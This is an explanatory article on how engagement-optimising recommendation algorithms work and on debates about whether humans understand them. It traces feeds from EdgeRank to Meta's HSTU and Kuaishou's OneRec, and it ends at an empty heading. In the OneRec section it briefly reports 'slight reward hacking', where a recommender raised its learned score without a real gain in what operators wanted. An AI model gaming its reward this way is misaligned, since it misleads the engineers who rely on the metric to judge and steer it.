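# Human understanding of engagement-optimising recommendation algorithms, and its loss

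## What is an engagement-optimising recommender, and what counts as understanding one?

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items such as posts or videos for a particular person. Recommenders fill the Facebook and Instagram feeds, the YouTube home page, TikTok's For You page and the rows of films on Netflix. Most large social media recommenders rely on predictions of engagement, meaning measurable user actions such as clicks, likes, comments, reshares and watch time. Roughly speaking, they put the items a person is predicted to be most likely to act on at the top, and give some actions more weight than others.

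The companies keep many details private, but the general design is public. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray pieced it together from company blog posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents, and found much the same sequence of steps on every major platform. Explore, the part of Instagram for discovering new photos and videos, is a convenient example because Meta, which owns Instagram, has described it more than once.

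### One request, from start to finish

When someone opens Explore, the software has to choose from billions of items and show the page almost at once. A model that ranks items well is far too slow to run on all of them, so the software works in stages, each running a slower model on fewer items than the last.

The first stage, retrieval, cuts the whole pool down to hundreds or thousands of candidates. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a description the company updated in June 2026, gives a figure of up to 1,500. Some candidates can come from simple rules, such as picking whatever is trending, and others come from embeddings. An embedding is a learned list of numbers that places a user or an item near similar ones, much as coordinates place a town on a map.

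Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) explains how the company produces these lists. One neural network turns facts about the user into an embedding, and a second does the same for the item. Training adjusts both networks so that a user's embedding lies close to those of the items the user engaged with. The software computes item embeddings in advance. When the request arrives, it computes a new embedding for the user and looks up the nearest items.

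"Nearest" is meant geometrically. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes a feed that compares two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. In an invented example, a user is at (3, 1) and two posts are at (2, 1) and (1, 3). The cosines between the user and the posts are about 0.99 and 0.60, so the first post is the better candidate. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody decided what any one of them stands for. LinkedIn uses a language model to compute embeddings from the text of members' profiles and posts, and retrieves 2,000 candidates from hundreds of millions within a few milliseconds.

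On Explore, a fairly light model then reduces the 1,500 candidates to 100 and passes them to the ranking model, the learned model that predicts how likely the person is to take each action on each candidate. Meta's long list of actions includes liking, saving, commenting, following the author, watching more than 95% of a video, leaving a video within three seconds, tapping "Not Interested", and reusing a video's audio in one's own. Meta also names some of the inputs for each prediction. The inputs for predicting a like include how many posts the person has liked recently.

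A scoring formula turns these predictions into one number per item, and the software sorts the items by that number. Filters and diversity rules then remove or demote potentially harmful items and stop one author from filling the page. The order varies. In X's published code, filters for muted accounts and already-seen posts run before the scoring, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

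After the page appears, the software logs what the person scrolls past, taps and lingers on as data for further training. At LinkedIn, each row of training data holds facts about a post, facts about a member, and a yes or no for whether that member reacted, commented, lingered or otherwise engaged. Meta wrote in 2023 that it could retrain Explore's ranking models every hour. The model behind this evening's feed may therefore differ slightly from this morning's, partly because of what users did in between.

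### The scoring formula

In the form that Meta gives for Explore, the formula begins like this:

score = W(click) × P(click) + W(like) × P(like) − W(see less) × P(see less) + …

Each P is the ranking model's predicted probability of an action. Each W is a weight, usually set by people, for how much that action should count. An action that signals dislike gets a minus sign.

Two invented posts show what the weights do. The ranking model estimates that a certain user has a 10% chance of liking post A, a 1% chance of commenting on it and a 0.2% chance of resharing it. Post B is less likely to get a like and more likely to start a conversation.

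| | P(like) | P(comment) | P(reshare) | Score with weights 1, 10, 20 | Score with equal weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.24 | 0.112 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.42 | 0.074 |

With weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a comment and 20 for a reshare, A scores 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.24 and B scores 0.04 + 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.42, so B ranks higher. With equal weights, A ranks higher, even though the posts, the user and the predictions are the same.

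Anyone can check this arithmetic by hand, but the probabilities can't be checked that way. B wins mostly because of its 0.03 for a comment. If the ranking model had put out 0.01 instead, B would have scored 0.22 and lost. The model produced the 0.03 from its inputs through a very large number of learned parameters acting together, with no step-by-step working for a person to read. Engineers can check such predictions in bulk, by testing whether about 3% of people commented across all the cases where the model put out 0.03. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) describes a check of this kind on Instagram, which runs more than 1,000 models. The check divides the predicted rate of an action by the actual rate, so a perfect result is 1. A model can pass it without anyone knowing why the model gave post B 0.03.

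Real formulas are longer. A simplified example in *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical article on feeds and authenticity, also subtracts 6 times the probability that an account is fake and 10 times the probability that an item is clickbait. Thorburn and colleagues point out that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. Facebook set the weights by hand for the score it introduced in 2018, but some companies let an algorithm search for the weights that best serve a chosen goal, and some vary the weights from user to user.

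### Why engagement, when companies care about something else

A company that runs a feed mostly cares about revenue and about whether people will still be using the product next year. Neither goal helps much in deciding what to show one person at a given moment. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan points out that there is no good way to measure how such a small decision affects a distant goal, whereas engagement gives feedback on every post. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues at Pinterest (2026) describe a similar difficulty in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, where return visits are sparse, delayed and only partly attributable to earlier recommendations. A user who comes back next week may do so because of any of the images she saw today, or for an unrelated reason.

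So companies use proxy metrics, which are easy to measure and stand in for what the company or the user wants. Good ones are hard to pick. Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour on a single day that came before a user's change from rare to regular use of Pinterest. Clicks looked like a good sign when the researchers ranked the day's figure against the user's own history, but a bad sign when they compared the day's clicks per item seen with the user's usual rate. Saving an item was a good sign either way. These are correlations, so they show which proxies are worth trying, but not what makes people return.

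Companies run A/B tests to find out what a change causes. They give randomly chosen users a changed system and compare them with the rest. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, and a typical one lasts from three days to three months. Sigerson and colleagues describe the standard problem as using seven days of clicks, likes and comments to predict how a change in ranking will affect the number of daily users six months later.

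The workshop participants thought that short-run and long-run effects usually go in the same direction. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. But two months is still short, and the participants conceded that systematic public evidence is scarce. There are also known exceptions. When YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classed as trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of the comparison group. A team that judged by watch time alone and stopped at three weeks would have wrongly rejected the change.

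Still, ranking by engagement appears to deliver much of what the companies want. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments from 2020 that gave some users a feed ordered mainly by time. Over three months, those users spent on average 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram than users with the full production ranking. That ranking contains many other terms, so engagement predictions may not explain the whole difference.

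### Five levels of understanding

Writers explaining these systems to the public disagree about how understandable they are. Thorburn and colleagues say that "the basic operation of these systems is not mysterious", while Chris Meserole, in Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?*, calls large deep-learning recommenders "effectively impossible to comprehend and interpret". Both describe nearly the same pipeline. They differ mostly on what it would take to understand it, so it helps to separate five things a person might know.

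| Level | A question someone might want answered | Who might be able to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The objective | What is the company tuning this feed to increase? | Company leaders, and the engineers who set the weights |
| The code and inputs | What data does the software use, and what does it do with them at each step? | Engineers; regulators and outside researchers if they get access |
| The learned model | What patterns in people's behaviour has the ranking model picked up? | Engineers and specialist researchers, in part |
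| A single recommendation | Why did this post come first for me this morning? | Engineers with the logs, in part; the user, in part |
| The effects | Does the feed change how people feel, what they believe or how they treat each other? | Company researchers and outside researchers, through experiments |

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four things people can mean by a feed's objective: a company-wide target, such as daily users; a target that a team pursues over six to twelve months; the measures used to decide, after a week or two of testing, whether a change goes live; and the terms in the scoring formula. An executive who says that the feed maximises daily users and an engineer who says that it maximises predicted likes and comments can therefore both be right.

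Someone can understand one level well and another hardly at all. The engineer who wrote the scoring formula for posts A and B can recite the weights without being able to explain the 0.03. The executive who chose the objective may never have read the code. An outside researcher might show by experiment, without seeing the code, that a feed makes people angrier. Meserole argues that reading the code and the trained parameters reveals little about a recommender's effects, and that watching what it recommends to whom reveals more. Narayanan says in one essay both that recommendation algorithms are simple to understand and that researchers are nowhere near explaining the feedback loops between algorithms and users. Narayanan's two claims are compatible because the first is about the objective and the inputs and the second is about the effects.

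Philosophers have made a similar point about computer programs in general. *Contextual Trust* (2023) describes Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing the rules a program follows, knowing how those rules are written in code, and knowing what happened on a particular run. Creel holds that someone can have one kind of knowledge without another. The same rules can be coded in many ways, and neither the rules nor the code include the data used in a particular run. The five levels add the learned model and the effects on people, which both matter a good deal for feeds.

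The level that matters depends on who is asking. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) argues that people in different roles need different kinds of knowledge about a system, so it can be opaque to one person and not to another. For example, a list of embeddings might help an engineer repair a faulty prediction, but it is of little use to a regulator worried about teenagers' sleep. A user doesn't see the weights, probabilities or scores, but she may know that she lingered on a video because it disgusted her, while the log records only the number of seconds.

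## What do people mean when they say nobody understands the algorithm?

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci said in a 2017 TED talk that "we no longer really understand how these complex algorithms work". Her example, in the transcript published by The Singju Post, is advertising rather than a feed. Software analyses people who have bought tickets to Las Vegas, then picks out new people who are likely to buy one. She complained that nobody understands how the software sorts them. Of the five levels, she was talking about the learned model.

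Chris Meserole's Brookings article makes a more technical case, based on the size of these systems. A platform with a billion users and a trillion items has 10²¹ possible pairs of user and item. Most users never interact with most items, so the model has to make predictions about nearly all of those pairs, and Meserole says it needs an extraordinary number of parameters to do this well. The article gives 12 trillion for the model behind Facebook's feed, against 175 billion for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Meserole concludes that nobody can reliably identify why such a system made a particular recommendation. These totals somewhat overstate the difficulty, because most of the parameters in recommenders of this type are stored embeddings, and a single prediction uses only a tiny fraction of them.

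Other versions of the claim combine several complaints. An article in The Conversation argues that nobody can settle whether YouTube radicalises people, because "we don't understand how it works". It blames the company's secrecy in one place and the complexity of machine learning in another, yet it states flatly that the whole point of the system is to maximise watch time. The article also cites Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube employee who worked on the recommendations, but his reported criticism implies that he understands the system fairly well. He says YouTube favours conspiracy theories and false videos, which keep people on the site for longer.

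Some writers who say this are more concerned with control than with understanding. A London School of Economics blog post quotes the reviewer David Auerbach on Google's search engine: "even those on the inside can't control the effects of their algorithms". The worry is older than today's learned models. An essay in Eurozine describes a 1987 debate in the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, in which the moderator said that complex operations were "often impenetrable even to the programmers who wrote the program".

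### The case that feeds are simple

In the best-known reply, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan argues that public debate wrongly treats these algorithms as black boxes too complicated to understand. Their inputs are straightforward, and so are the goals engineers train them for. Most of the big platforms' systems predict how a person will respond to a post from how similar people responded to similar posts. Companies keep some details secret, but Narayanan calls that a separate problem, since secret details need not be hard to understand. People understand how cars and smartphones work even though many of the details are proprietary.

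The article in The Conversation also compares a recommender to a car, but makes the opposite point, that studying YouTube from outside is like trying to understand a car without opening the bonnet. Both comparisons are fair. Someone who has never opened a bonnet can know what an engine is for and why it needs fuel, but probably can't tell why a particular car won't start.

Knowing the objective and the inputs can explain some odd results without anyone inspecting the parameters. Narayanan's example is online ads that show earwax or toenail fungus. He thinks the cause is almost certainly the optimisation of click rates, not a psychologist's design or an advertiser's malice. Click rates for ads are so low that a picture succeeds if even 0.1% of people click on it out of morbid curiosity, and the software does not count the people who recoil.

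In discussions of AI safety, some people call recommenders practically transparent compared with large language models. They have in mind a design in which engineers define many input features by hand, such as the age of a post, and a fairly small neural network uses these to predict several kinds of engagement. Data scientists work out a formula to combine the predictions, and the team runs an A/B test on every adjustment. On this view, only the social side effects are hard to predict.

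The usual reply is that newer recommenders are themselves transformers, the kind of neural network behind large language models. LinkedIn, for example, already uses a language model in its retrieval stage. A feed that depends on such a model is no longer easier to understand than a language model. Even the older design gives no readable reason for a particular prediction, though a person at least chose and named its inputs.

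### Secrecy, illiteracy and scale

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word, opacity, for several conditions. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) separates three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people can't read code. The third comes from how machine learning works at the scale that makes it useful. Burrell describes it as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and the way people reason.

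Suppose a model has 1,000 inputs. If each input raised or lowered the prediction by a fixed amount, a patient person could read through the list of effects. But in a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on others. The time of day might matter only for short videos, and then only for people who rarely comment. Among 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. A person explaining a choice mentions two or three things that have names, while the network can use many more, in combinations that nobody has a word for.

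Each source of opacity calls for a different remedy. A company can end secrecy by publishing, and a user who can't read code can learn to or ask somebody who can. Neither remedy removes the mismatch. *Seeing without knowing*, by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, similarly questions the assumption that being able to see a system means being able to know how it works and govern it. Narayanan's argument is strong against secrecy and illiteracy, but Tufekci and Meserole are mostly talking about the mismatch, and pointing out that the objective is simple doesn't answer them.

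### Opaque to whom, and for how long?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys's definitions of opacity, written for scientific simulations, fit feeds well. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2008), a process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not then know every epistemically relevant element of it. These are roughly the elements someone would need to judge the result, and they vary with the kind of process. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

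Facebook's ranking is opaque to a user who doesn't know the weights in its scoring formula, but the company could close that particular gap by publishing them. Publishing the model parameters would not help her in the same way, because reading 12 trillion of them at one per second would take about 380,000 years.

Humphreys also contrasts essential opacity with the division of labour in science, where no one person understands a whole project but its members together understand all the parts. "Nobody understands the feed" might be true of a company in this milder sense, with each team understanding its own part.

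The definition sets a very high standard, because one missing element is enough to make a process opaque. A post on Crooked Timber (2026) points out that people have long recognised such processes in nature, in society and in their own heads, much of which they can't observe. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* argues that opacity comes in degrees. *Opacity thought through* proposes measuring it by how difficult it is for humans to know and understand why a method's outcomes arise. That seems closer to what worries people about feeds, because a user who asks why a video appeared wants an explanation they can understand rather than a list of every calculation.

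Humphreys attributes opacity partly to the speed of computation. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that speed is not the obstacle. A trivial calculation also runs too fast to watch, but a programmer can still understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. Slowing down a very long computation would not help much, because reading through it might take more than a lifetime, and the reader might still not know how the steps worked together or how much each contributed.

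Creel focuses on the opacity that remains even for skilled people with full access, rather than on opacity caused by secrecy or technical illiteracy. She calls the three kinds of knowledge described earlier functional transparency (the rules a program follows), structural transparency (how the code carries them out) and run transparency (what happened in a particular run).

Neural networks complicate the question because they involve two algorithms, the procedure that does the learning and the rule it produces. Engineers wrote the learning procedure and know how it works. Creel says that someone with the trained weights of a smaller network could also trace how every artificial neuron responds to a new picture and arrive at the network's classification. That person still wouldn't know why the network got it right. Likewise, an engineer with the logs and parameters could recompute the 0.03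 that put post B first in the earlier example without understanding any better why this user was likely to comment. The popular claim is best supported for the learned rule, which lacks functional transparency, though researchers have tools that recover some of it.

Run transparency also matters because data can introduce bias that neither the algorithm nor the code will show. Creel's example is software that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending and uses past arrests as an input. If the police arrest members of one racial group more readily for the same conduct, the scores will carry that bias, and someone has to know how the data were produced to recognise it. A feed that retrains every hour on its users' behaviour presents the same difficulty, with data that keep changing.

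### From "nobody can follow it" to "nobody understands it"

Even if no human being can follow every parameter of a ranking model, someone may still understand the recommender. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagines a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a mountain of tape, and Weinberg asks how anyone would recognise temperature or turbulence in it. People measured temperature long before they knew much about molecules. Following every part is not necessary for understanding the whole, and it may not be sufficient.

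The inference fails most clearly for the objective. If a company tunes its feed for watch time, somebody there chose that goal, and the number of parameters doesn't affect whether that person knows it. The code and its inputs may be hard to keep track of in a large company, but for the same reasons as any big piece of software. The parameters begin to matter in the learned model. Even there, engineers can check its predictions in bulk, as Meta does on Instagram, and learn where it goes wrong without learning why.

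Meserole's conclusion applies best to a single recommendation, but even that can be partly explained. Someone with access to the model could change one input, run the model again and see whether the same post still comes first. The article in The Conversation recommends explanations built on this idea. For example, a bank's software might report that an applicant would have got the loan if she had been over 18 and free of debt. The author admits that this is harder on YouTube, where any video could in theory have appeared. There may also be less to explain than the user expects. Narayanan reports that on most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, so a post could come first because the model gave it a 0.9% chance of engagement and the runner-up 0.8%.

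People do lack a good understanding of the effects, but the parameters are not the main reason. Narayanan shows this with simulations of a social network in which every user follows the same known rule, resharing what they see with a certain probability. Two runs on the same network can differ greatly in how many people a post reaches and which people. In another simulation, making users 10% less likely to see a post hardly changes its reach, while making them 20% less likely cuts it tenfold. Nothing in these simulations is secret, and they contain no learned model. A real feed adds a learned model and users who change their behaviour in response to it, so publishing every parameter would still leave most of the effects unknown.

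Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, takes this reasoning nearly as far as it can go, calling the claim that a computer system is inscrutable a category error. Kroll argues that people build a system for a purpose and judge it fit before they use it, so they must have reasons that others can examine. For instance, it is hard to tell why a particular ad reached a particular person, but companies spend heavily on ad systems because they can see that these bring in clicks and profit. Kroll regards the missing explanation as a design choice, and attributes opacity to the power that a system's controllers hold over the people it affects.

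This argument is persuasive about the objective and the code, but much less so about the effects. A company can have excellent evidence that its feed raises watch time and no evidence about whether it makes teenagers sleep worse. Kroll would call it malpractice to put an inadequate system into use. That may be the right word, but blaming the company doesn't show how its feed affects people.

### Human editors are opaque too

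Editors and producers used to decide which stories reached the most people, and nobody could inspect their brains. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) builds a general argument on this kind of comparison, mostly with bail, loans and other official decisions in mind. People can give reasons for their decisions, but giving a reason is different from revealing the process that led to the decision. The paper quotes a researcher who says that much of human decision-making depends on the first few seconds and on how much the decider likes the applicant, so a well-groomed young person has a better chance of a loan than an unshaven one. People also mistake their own motives and invent reasons afterwards.

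Zerilli and colleagues support some form of legal right to explanations, but they object to asking software for its inner workings when people ask each other only for a short account of what mattered. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that reason is enough, and nobody asks for a description of her neurons. According to Young (2022), psychological research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggests that this double standard arises because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

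Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* rejects the argument, which it restates as two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human deciders, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* defends the double standard outright and identifies two kinds of situation where algorithms should meet a higher standard than people. Either way, the argument is about what people may fairly demand. If an editor and a feed are equally opaque, it may be unfair to complain only about the feed, but that doesn't help anyone understand it.

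A blind spot in a ranking model can affect everyone on the platform, while an editor's affects only one newspaper. Readers can compare that newspaper's front page with a rival's, but each user of a feed sees a different page, so they have no common front page to criticise. Feeds also change faster than editors do. Meserole notes that frequent retraining and redesign make recommenders hard to evaluate over time, so a finding about last spring's feed may no longer hold.

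Perhaps the most important difference is that an editor can answer questions. Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues hold that people can in principle explain their decisions when asked, a claim that Zerilli and colleagues quote and dispute. Even if an editor's explanation is partly invented, her colleagues can argue with it and hold her to it next time.

A feed may rank one post above another without anyone having had a reason for that order. Narayanan imagines someone suggesting to a Facebook engineer that posts about work should rank a little higher during working hours. The engineer answers that if users really want this, the algorithm will discover it. An engineer who works this way doesn't need a view on which posts deserve attention.

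Somebody still decided to leave the matter to the data, and we can ask that person why. A ranking model can also be rerun on the same morning's inputs with one fact changed, which is impossible with an editor.

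## How did hand-written ranking rules give way to learned models?

When Facebook launched its News Feed in September 2006, people set its ranking by hand, adjusting what they called knobs. Chris Cox, a Facebook vice president, later described sitting in the office with a colleague, moving photos up a little and stories from apps down a little, according to MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead*. They relied on user feedback, often angry emails. Since then, engineers at Facebook and elsewhere have gradually handed more of these decisions to learned models, and each handover has made some part of the system harder to understand.

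### EdgeRank, a formula people wrote

By 2010 the knobs had become a formula called EdgeRank. An "edge" was Facebook's word for an interaction with a post. As The Next Web's *Everything you need to know about Facebook's EdgeRank* (2011) explains, publishing a post created its first edge, and every like, tag or comment added another. The formula gave each edge a value and added the values up:

score = sum over all edges of (affinity × weight × time decay)

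Affinity measured how close the viewer was to the person who created the edge. Weight depended on the type of content or action, and time decay made older edges count for less.

Suppose photos have a weight of 3, comments 2 and plain text 1, and the time decay is 1 divided by the age in hours. (Facebook never published its real numbers.) A woman has an affinity of 0.9 with her sister, who posted text three hours ago, and 0.2 with an old classmate, who posted a photo one hour ago. The sister's post scores 0.9 × 1 × 1/3 = 0.3 and the classmate's photo scores 0.2 × 3 × 1 = 0.6, so the photo comes first. But if a friend with an affinity of 0.5 commented on the sister's post two hours ago, the comment adds 0.5 × 2 × 1/2 = 0.5, which raises the post's score to 0.8 and moves it to the top.

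People had decided everything in this calculation. According to Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, even affinity came from a hand-written formula, which included factors such as whether the viewer had recently interacted with the poster. The weights reflected engineers' guesses about which types of content were more engaging. An engineer at Facebook could therefore fully explain any post's position. Outsiders couldn't, because the company kept the weights secret, and they had to guess from small tests that comments counted most. Even an engineer who knew that photos had a weight of 3 might not have known whether 3 was a good choice or how it affected people.

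### Matrix factorisation and attributes without names

Shops and film sites had begun to learn from customers' behaviour earlier. Amazon's recommendations in the late 1990s relied on customers who bought one thing also buying another, a reason that customers could understand. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million ratings by half a million users and offered a million dollars for the most accurate way to predict ratings. Matrix factorisation, the method that came to dominate the contest, predicted ratings without giving a reason of this kind.

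Here is an invented example with three people and three films. Cara hasn't seen film Y.

| | Film W | Film X | Film Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Cara | 2 | 2 | ? |

The software gives each person and each film two numbers, which can start out random. To predict a rating, it multiplies the person's first number by the film's first number, does the same with the second numbers, and adds the results. It then adjusts all the numbers until the predictions match the known ratings. One solution is (4, 1) for Ana, (1, 3) for Ben and (2, 2) for Cara, with (1, 0) for W, (0, 1) for X and (1, 1) for Y. Cara's predicted rating for Y is 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4.

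The table doesn't show what the two attributes mean. Someone who had watched the films might decide that the first means "funny" and the second "informative", the labels Narayanan uses in a similar example. But other numbers fit the table equally well. Ana could be (2.5, 1.5), Ben (2, −1) and Cara (2, 0), with W at (1, 1), X at (1, −1) and Y at (2, 0). Every prediction is the same as before, so the ratings alone give no reason to prefer either set of numbers, but a film's first number now means "funny plus informative" and its second "funny minus informative".

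Amazon's method needed no attributes, only records of which items people had bought together. With matrix factorisation, people choose the target (here, a star rating) and the number of attributes, and the software finds the attributes. Knowledge of the learned model therefore starts to weaken here. The attributes often correspond to something real, and Narayanan points out that with enough ratings the method will rediscover genres without being given genre labels. But predictions alone made an unsatisfying product, and Netflix now labels its rows with phrases such as "feel-good comedy dramas".

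Narayanan calls matrix factorisation a nonstarter for social media, because Netflix had only about 18,000 titles at the time and a social platform has billions of posts. That seems too strong, at least for YouTube. According to *Covington 2016*, a set of notes on YouTube's recommender, the site used matrix factorisation for retrieval before it switched to deep learning.

### Deep learning takes over the predictions

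Facebook stopped using EdgeRank around the start of 2011 and replaced it with machine learning. Two and a half years later Lars Backstrom, the engineering manager for feed ranking, estimated that the new model had as many as 100,000 weights. Affinity, content type and the age of a post still mattered, but affinity now had categories and sub-categories, and the inputs included the user's phone and connection speed.

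Although the model was far bigger, engineers had fewer settings to adjust. Nobody needed to decide how much a photo should count, because the model could learn to favour photos for one person and events for another. People still intervened at times, as when Facebook's 2018 formula kept a manual preference for friends and family.

YouTube made a similar change with deep neural networks. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes one network for retrieval and another for ranking. Downes notes in a post on the paper that the models learned about a billion parameters from hundreds of billions of examples.

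People still chose what the ranking network should predict. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click, and misleading thumbnails flourished. It then switched to expected watch time. If a video has a 10% chance of a click and people who click watch for one minute, its expected watch time is 0.1 minutes. A video with a 4% chance of a click that people watch for five minutes has an expected watch time of 0.2 minutes, so it ranks higher.

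The objective was as easy to understand as before, but individual predictions became harder to explain. In the example with Cara, each attribute contributed 2 of the predicted 4 points, so someone could say how much each one mattered even if they couldn't name it. A deep network's prediction doesn't divide up as neatly, because the effect of one input depends on others.

By 2021 Facebook's feed had taken this approach further, using multitask neural networks to predict likes, comments, shares and other actions, as Facebook (2021) explained on its engineering blog. A multitask network makes several predictions and shares much of its internal calculation between them, so training it on comments can also change its predictions of likes. The system had thousands of signals to evaluate for each person. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, a companion article by Lada, Wang and Yan,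 calls the system "incredibly complex, with many layers".

The last step was still a weighted sum, which Facebook says it chose because it was simple and tractable. The company surveyed users about which interactions they found meaningful and used the answers to guide the weights, which could also differ from person to person. In 2010 people at Facebook had decided how much a photo should count, whereas in 2021 they decided how much a like should count and used the networks to predict whether a photo would get one.

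### A person's history as a string of tokens

At this stage engineers still chose and named most of the inputs. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the kind of ranking model that Meta and other large companies had used for about a decade. Such a model could have thousands of features, most of them made by hand from raw records. One feature might be the share of posts on a certain topic that a user had clicked on. An engineer could look up that number for a given user, remove the feature from the model, and see how the predictions changed.

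Meta's replacement, HSTU (Hierarchical Sequential Transduction Unit), drops most of these features. It treats a person's history as a string of tokens, the units that a language model processes. For ranking, the string alternates between items and actions: cooking video, liked, news clip, skipped, football clip, shared. To evaluate a new post, the software adds it to the end of the string and the network predicts the user's next action, much as a language model predicts the next word. Facts that change slowly, such as the user's language or the creators she follows, go into the same string.

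The click rate for football posts is no longer an input, but the string contains the football clips and what the user did with them. A large enough network can in principle work out the rate, or something more useful, from these. Zhai and colleagues tested whether the handmade features had mattered by giving the older model only the raw inputs that HSTU used. Its predictions became clearly worse, while HSTU beat even the older model with its full set of features. So HSTU probably recovers much of what the engineers had supplied by hand. But nobody has to know which quantities it computes, and they aren't labelled.

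The reported gains were large. In live tests of ranking, Meta's main measure of engagement rose by 12.4% and its main measure of consumption by 4.4%, compared with a model that hundreds of people had refined over several years. The new models reached 1.5 trillion parameters, whereas the older design had stopped improving at about 200 billion. With less computing power, the older design could still perform better because of its handmade features, which suggests that the engineers had fairly good ideas about what mattered. X has since removed hand-engineered features from its own ranking too.

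Zhai and colleagues also tested a version of the model that used only the content of items. It put the right item among its top 100 candidates in 11.6% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the full version. So someone who knows exactly what a post is about may still know little about why the model picked it.

### One model from history to feed

HSTU changed how retrieval and ranking work but kept them as separate tasks. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company with about 400 million daily users across its main app and a lighter version, later merged the two tasks in a model called OneRec. The model reads a user's history and generates the list of videos to show, roughly as a chatbot generates a sentence.

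A chatbot chooses from a fixed vocabulary of word pieces, but Kuaishou has billions of videos and gets new ones all the time. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company turns each video into a three-part code, like an address that gives a city, a street and a house. The software starts with an embedding based on the video's caption, speech, images and on-screen text, and on which videos appeal to the same users. In one version, it groups all the embeddings into 8,192 clusters, and the nearest cluster gives the first part of the code. It then subtracts the centre of that cluster from the embedding and clusters what is left to get the second part, and repeats this for the third. This allows about 550 billion codes.

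Nobody chooses the clusters, but people can often name them afterwards because, in Kuaishou's published examples, the first part corresponds to a broad category and the later parts to finer ones.

Since there are far more codes than videos, the model can generate a code that matches no video. The share of such codes rose to over half when Kuaishou added reinforcement learning, which trains the model to make the candidates it generates that earn high rewards more likely. An extra reward for valid codes raised the valid share to 95%.

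OneRec also replaces part of the scoring formula with a learned model. According to the report, weights set by hand are inaccurate and the same for everybody. Kuaishou instead trained another network to produce a single "preference score" for each user and video, using records of what people watched, liked and commented on. Engineers still set how much each action counts during training. But the final score is no longer a sum like the one for posts A and B, where anyone could see that predicted comments contributed 0.30 of B's 0.42.

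This makes even the objective a little harder to state, and Kuaishou's experiments show how much the choice of objective matters. When researchers rewarded the model only for the predicted chance that a user would watch a video, time in the app rose by up to 1.8% in some tests, but the number of videos viewed fell by around 15%. In another comparison, a change to the training raised the predicted score by 5.6% but time in the app by only 0.04%. The report attributes this to "slight reward hacking", meaning that the model had learned to raise the score without a matching improvement in what the company wanted.

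People can still change what the model recommends by adjusting its reward. Without this adjustment, OneRec showed many more videos from content farms, which repost and cut up other people's clips. Engineers lowered the reward for those videos whenever their share passed a limit, and their exposure fell by 9.59% while watch time held steady.

Kuaishou published three main accounts of the model: *OneRec* (2025) in February, the technical report in June and *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) in August. Their results look small beside Meta's, but Meta counted particular kinds of user action, while Kuaishou mostly measured time spent in the whole app and regards a change of 0.1% as significant.

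| Account | Parameters | Reported gain in live tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues (Meta) | 1.5 trillion | 12.4% in main engagement measure |
| *OneRec* | 1 billion | 1.68% in total watch time |
| *OneRec Technical Report* | 15 million to 2.6 billion | 0.54% in app time; 1.24% on the lighter app |
| *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* | Up to 8 billion | 0.467% in app time; 0.741% on the lighter app |

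The June figures come from using OneRec to replace only the stored recommendations that Kuaishou had been serving at busy hours to save computing power. In an appendix that compares OneRec with a group for whom the old system made every recommendation fresh, the gains shrink to 0.20% and 0.55%. So more than half of the headline improvement seems to have come from no longer serving stored recommendations.

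On its own, the generative network roughly matched the old pipeline on time spent in the app and got 2% fewer likes on the main app. The bigger gains appeared only when the preference-scoring network selected from what OneRec had generated.

Kuaishou has nevertheless continued this work. *OneLoc* (2025) describes a related model that the company used for local services, and *Discrimination Is Generation* (2026) cites OneMall, a family of generative recommenders for Kuaishou's online shopping.

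### Were the older systems easier to follow?

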